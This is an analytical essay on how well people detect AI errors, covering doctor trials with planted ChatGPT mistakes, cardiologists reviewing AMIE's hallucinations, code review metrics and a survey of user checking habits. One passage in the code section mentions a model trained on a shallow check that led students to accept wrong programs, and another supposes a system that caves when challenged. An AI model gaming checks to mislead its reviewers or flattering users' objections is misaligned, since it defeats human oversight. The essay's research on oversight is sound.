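Teaching doctors how AI goes wrong might help them spot its errors where medical experience doesn't. *Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) sets out the protocol for a randomised trial in Pakistan, and *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the results. All 44 doctors had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for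 three of the six cases.

Doctors with error-free recommendations put the right diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for doctors with the flawed set. On a broader score for the quality of their reasoning, the two groups averaged 84.9% and 73.3%, respectively.

These averages cover all six cases, including the three where both groups had sound advice. If the planted errors did not lower the second group's score on those three, it must have got only about 62% of the other three right (the average of 90.5% and 61.7% is 76.1%). That 62% includes doctors who never looked at the advice, since only about 70% in each group consulted ChatGPT, according to a summary by NEJM Clinician. If the same share consulted it on the flawed cases and the other doctors did as well as usual, those who read wrong advice were right about half the time.

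The course therefore didn't fully protect doctors from AI errors. It may have helped, but the trial couldn't measure this because it had no untrained group. It also had no group without AI, so it doesn't show how many of these mistakes the doctors would have made anyway.

Doctors also fail to use correct advice from AI models. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an earlier randomised trial in which access to GPT-4 barely changed doctors' diagnostic scores (76% with it and 74% without), although GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The doctors must have left much of its correct advice unused. If a hospital responded to the Pakistani trial by telling its doctors to be more sceptical, they could end up using even less of it.

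The same review reports a Swedish trial with about 106,000 women, in which radiologists using AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women screened, compared with 5.0 for standard reading by two radiologists. The experiments with wrong advice do not imply that AI makes doctors worse overall. The review treats the evidence that wrong advice harms doctors' performance as preliminary, because it comes from small or limited studies.

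### Why the cardiologists seemed to do better

*A large language model for complex cardiology care* (O'Sullivan, Palepu and colleagues, 2026) is more reassuring. It concludes that cardiologists usually identify the hallucinations of AMIE, an experimental medical system from Google built on Gemini 2.0 Flash. Hallucinations here are statements that the patient's data don't support. The study gave nine general cardiologists the records of 107 real patients with suspected inherited heart disease. Two cardiologists assessed each patient, one alone and one with AMIE.

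That conclusion rests on the cardiologists' own reports, which noted a clinically significant hallucination in seven of the 107 cases. Without an independent count of AMIE's mistakes, we can't tell how many the cardiologists missed or calculate a detection rate.

The trial allows a rough estimate of the share of AMIE's serious errors that cardiologists caught. Heart specialists who didn't know which assessments had involved AMIE found clinically significant errors in 14 of the 107 assisted assessments. The cardiologists may have caught all seven of AMIE's serious hallucinations if none of these errors came from AMIE, but only seven out of 21, or a third, if all of them did. The count of seven is also uncertain, because some of the reported hallucinations were diagnoses the cardiologist disagreed with, and AMIE may have been right about those.

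There is better evidence that AMIE helped overall. The specialists found significant errors in 26 of the unassisted assessments, nearly twice as many as in the assisted ones, so anything the cardiologists missed did not outweigh the benefit.

The contrast with the other medical studies is therefore smaller than it first appears, but the cardiologists had several advantages, including more evidence than the AI. AMIE had only written reports, while the cardiologists could also look at the heart scans and other raw test data. In one case, two tests gave different values for how well the heart was pumping, and AMIE concluded that one must be wrong. The patient's chart showed that both were right, because the patient had been treated between the tests.

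Whether users catch an error also depends on its type. AMIE described one patient as having hypertrabeculation (too many muscular ridges inside the heart), which the scan report didn't mention. A cardiologist can catch that by rereading the report. In the mammography experiment, the error was in the final judgment, and there was no document to check it against.

The cardiologists could also question AMIE, and when they asked about the ridges, its reply acknowledged the mistake. This is useful only if the system keeps its correct answers when challenged, because one that changed its answer whenever a doctor objected would also confirm the doctor's mistakes.

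Finally, the cardiologists had to say after every case whether AMIE had hallucinated or left something out. Expecting that question gave them a reason to look for errors. Hallucinations were rare in this trial, though, which should have made them harder to catch, since people tend to miss a larger share of things that rarely occur.

The order in which doctors see the advice probably doesn't explain the difference, because the cardiologists could read AMIE's assessment before forming their own, but it may still matter in practice. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, from Columbia's biomedical informatics department, describes research in which both doctors and laypeople deferred more to an AI when they saw its recommendation first.

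The medical experiments differ in all these ways at once, so they can't show which difference matters most. A better test would plant both kinds of error in the same system and show them to the same doctors. Some errors would contradict a document on the screen, and others would appear only in the final judgment.

### Code and other long outputs

Programmers reviewing an AI's code can run it, which gives them an advantage over most users, though a smaller one than one might expect. In *Looks Fine to Me*, the people overseeing coding agents ran tests but never the check that would have exposed a silent defect. Students in Wen and colleagues' experiment could also run tests, yet they accepted nearly half of the wrong programs after the model had been trained on a shallow check. Professional programmers might catch more errors, but they would face the same problem whenever a wrong program passes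 the tests they think to run.

Code review is also hard to score because a single verdict of right or wrong doesn't describe an output with dozens of changes, some of them faulty. Suppose an AI makes 40 changes to a program, five of which contain a defect. A reviewer comments on six changes, and three of those comments identify real defects.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | 3 of 5 defects | 60% |
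| False-alarm rate | 3 of 35 sound changes | 9% |
| Share of comments that are correct (precision) | 3 of 6 comments | 50% |
| Defects left in the program | 5 − 3 | 2 |

If the researchers had asked only whether the whole set of changes was acceptable, the reviewer would have received full marks for rejecting it. But the program would still contain two defects after the programmer fixed every problem the reviewer had commented on.

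The difference between the two ways of scoring grows with the number of defects. If a reviewer has an independent 70% chance of catching each of five defects, the chance of catching at least one is 99.8% (1 − 0.3⁵) and the chance of catching all five is 17% (0.7⁵). The first figure is relevant if finding any defect sends the work back for a complete rewrite, and the second if the program goes into use once the reported defects are fixed.

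False alarms add up in the same way. A reviewer who wrongly flags 5% of sound changes will flag at least one change in 87% of outputs with 40 changes and no defects. If any flag counts as rejecting the whole output, this reviewer will seem unable to recognise good work, despite judging 95% of the individual changes correctly.

Researchers therefore have to score individual changes or claims, but the false-alarm rate then depends on how they divide the output. In the example, three false alarms among 35 sound changes give a d′ of about 1.6. If researchers score by line instead, and the program has 600 lines with each defect occupying one, the same three false alarms are among 595 sound lines and d′ rises to 2.8, even though the reviewer did no better. It is safer to report the number of false alarms per review, or per 100 lines, and to calculate d′ only when everyone judges the same fixed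 list of claims.

The researchers also have to decide which comments match which defects. A comment such as "this function looks fragile" shouldn't count as finding a particular bug unless it identifies what goes wrong. The score should be the number of distinct defects correctly identified, even when two comments describe the same defect or one comment explains two. The researchers also need to check any comment that matches nothing in the answer key, since the key may be incomplete.

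Omissions need to be counted separately because there is no text to mark as wrong. O'Sullivan and colleagues asked cardiologists about hallucinations and omissions in separate questions. The cardiologists reported omissions in seven cases, such as a previous heart attack that AMIE had left out. They might not have reported these if they hadn't been asked about omissions specifically.

Defects also differ in how much harm they do. A reviewer who catches four spelling mistakes but misses a flaw that exposes customers' passwords has found 80% of the defects. Researchers can weight defects by severity, but they should set the weights before the test and also report the unweighted figures. When a test has only a few serious defects, listing which ones reviewers caught is more informative than an average.

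### What people say about checking

Everyday users rarely have a test to run or a specialist's knowledge, so they have to look things up. In *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,503 people in the United States about whether they do. The researchers, from Google and the Ad Council Research Institute, ran the survey between 8 and 14 May 2025 with a sample that matched the population on age, gender, ethnicity, region and income.

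Seventy per cent of respondents said that generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes, and only 2% said it never does. People who used AI and people who didn't were about equally aware that it makes mistakes.

An open question then asked whether they check the results, and if so, why and how. Of the 890 people who gave a usable answer:

| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| Check at least sometimes | 75% |
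| of whom: say that they "always" check | 13% |
| Check rarely or not at all | 24% |
| Check when a result looks suspicious | 11% |
| Check by comparing with other sources | 25% |

The last two rows overlap with the others, since people often gave several reasons or methods. Those who checked mostly used search engines and websites, and some followed the AI's own links. Some checked because the task was important or because a mistake would embarrass them at work. Those who didn't check said that the task didn't matter, that they trusted the AI, or that checking would use up the time they were trying to save. A few had checked at first and stopped once the AI seemed reliable.

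These figures probably overstate how much people check, because they are self-reported and checking sounds responsible. Respondents who said they check could be checking one answer in ten or nine in ten, and some meant only that they read the text through. Respondents were also using the models of early 2025. If newer models make fewer obvious mistakes, people may now be less inclined to check.

Some respondents described not only when they check information but also how well they think they can recognize errors. One said they might skip the check when they knew enough about the subject to judge the information themselves. People who check only when something looks suspicious must believe that most errors look suspicious. Kelley and colleagues point out that this strategy fails when an error is hard to spot.

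People who said they were very familiar with generative AI had 2.6 times the odds of saying that it often makes mistakes, compared with people who were unfamiliar with it, but they also had 2.3 times the odds of trusting its results. These opinions don't measure whether they can tell which answers are wrong. Measuring that would require testing them on answers from their own subject.

The survey also tested reactions to messages that might appear beside an AI's answer. People preferred being told to verify the results over being told that AI can make mistakes, and some wanted to know exactly how to check. These preferences are useful for choosing a message, but people may like a message and still not check the answer.

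### Ability and habit

A user can miss an error either by failing to recognise it or by never looking. Ability here means how many errors the user finds when asked to look, and habit means how often the user looks without being asked. The share of errors that the user catches in everyday use is:

errors caught = share of wrong answers checked × share of errors found in the answers checked

A user who checks 30% of answers and catches 70% of the errors in them catches 21% of all errors (0.30 × 0.70). Most tests of error detection would give this user a score of 70%, because they make participants judge every answer.

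Suppose the user receives 1,000 answers, 100 of them wrong, and spends two minutes on each check. The table shows what happens if either the ability or the habit improves.

| | Answers checked | Errors found when checking | Errors caught | Minutes of checking per error caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 30% | 70% | 21 of 100 | 29 |
| Better ability | 30% | 90% | 27 of 100 | 22 |
| More checking | 60% | 70% | 42 of 100 | 29 |
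| Checking everything | 100% | 70% | 70 of 100 | 29 |

At first the user misses 79 errors, 70 of them in answers the user did not check. Perfect ability to spot errors would therefore raise the number caught only from 21 to 30. Checking twice as many answers catches twice as many errors but takes twice as long, whereas better ability adds no checking time once the user has it.

The calculation assumes that users are as likely to check a wrong answer as a right one. People who check what looks suspicious should do better than that, but perhaps not by much. In the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, users' confidence in answers with default explanations had an AUC of about 0.59. At that level, a user who checked the 30% of answers that seemed least convincing would check about 41% of the wrong ones, assuming that confidence in right and wrong answers follows bell curves of equal width.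 The user would then catch about 28 errors instead of 21, while 59 wrong answers would go unchecked because they seemed more convincing.

The two factors can also affect each other. When an AI flags nothing, people may look less carefully. *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, a report on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, describes a study in which readers' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they found, fell from 71% to 39% when the AI missed the cancer. Eye tracking showed that they looked at these cases less. Reduced attention probably caused at least part of the drop, since the readers' knowledge of what cancer looks like can't have changed from one mammogram to the next.

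The same may be true of the radiologists Dratsch and colleagues tested. Their 45.5% depends on both how well they could judge the images and how carefully they looked after seeing the AI's suggestion. Training them to read mammograms better would address only their ability to judge the images.

To measure people's ability to spot errors separately from their habit of checking for them, researchers can give the same participants two tests. In the first, participants use the AI's answers, some with planted errors, to complete a task, and the researchers record which answers they check. In the second, participants judge a comparable set of answers one by one. This test has to come second because it tells participants that there are errors to find.

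If people catch 21% of errors in the first part and 70% in the second, the records of what they checked should show why. In the first part, they may have opened only 30% of the wrong answers and caught 70% of the errors in those. Or they may have opened 60% and caught only 35% of the errors in them, because people checking quickly during other work miss more than people judging carefully. People who open too few answers need a reason to check more, while people who miss errors in the answers they open need more time or a better method for each check.
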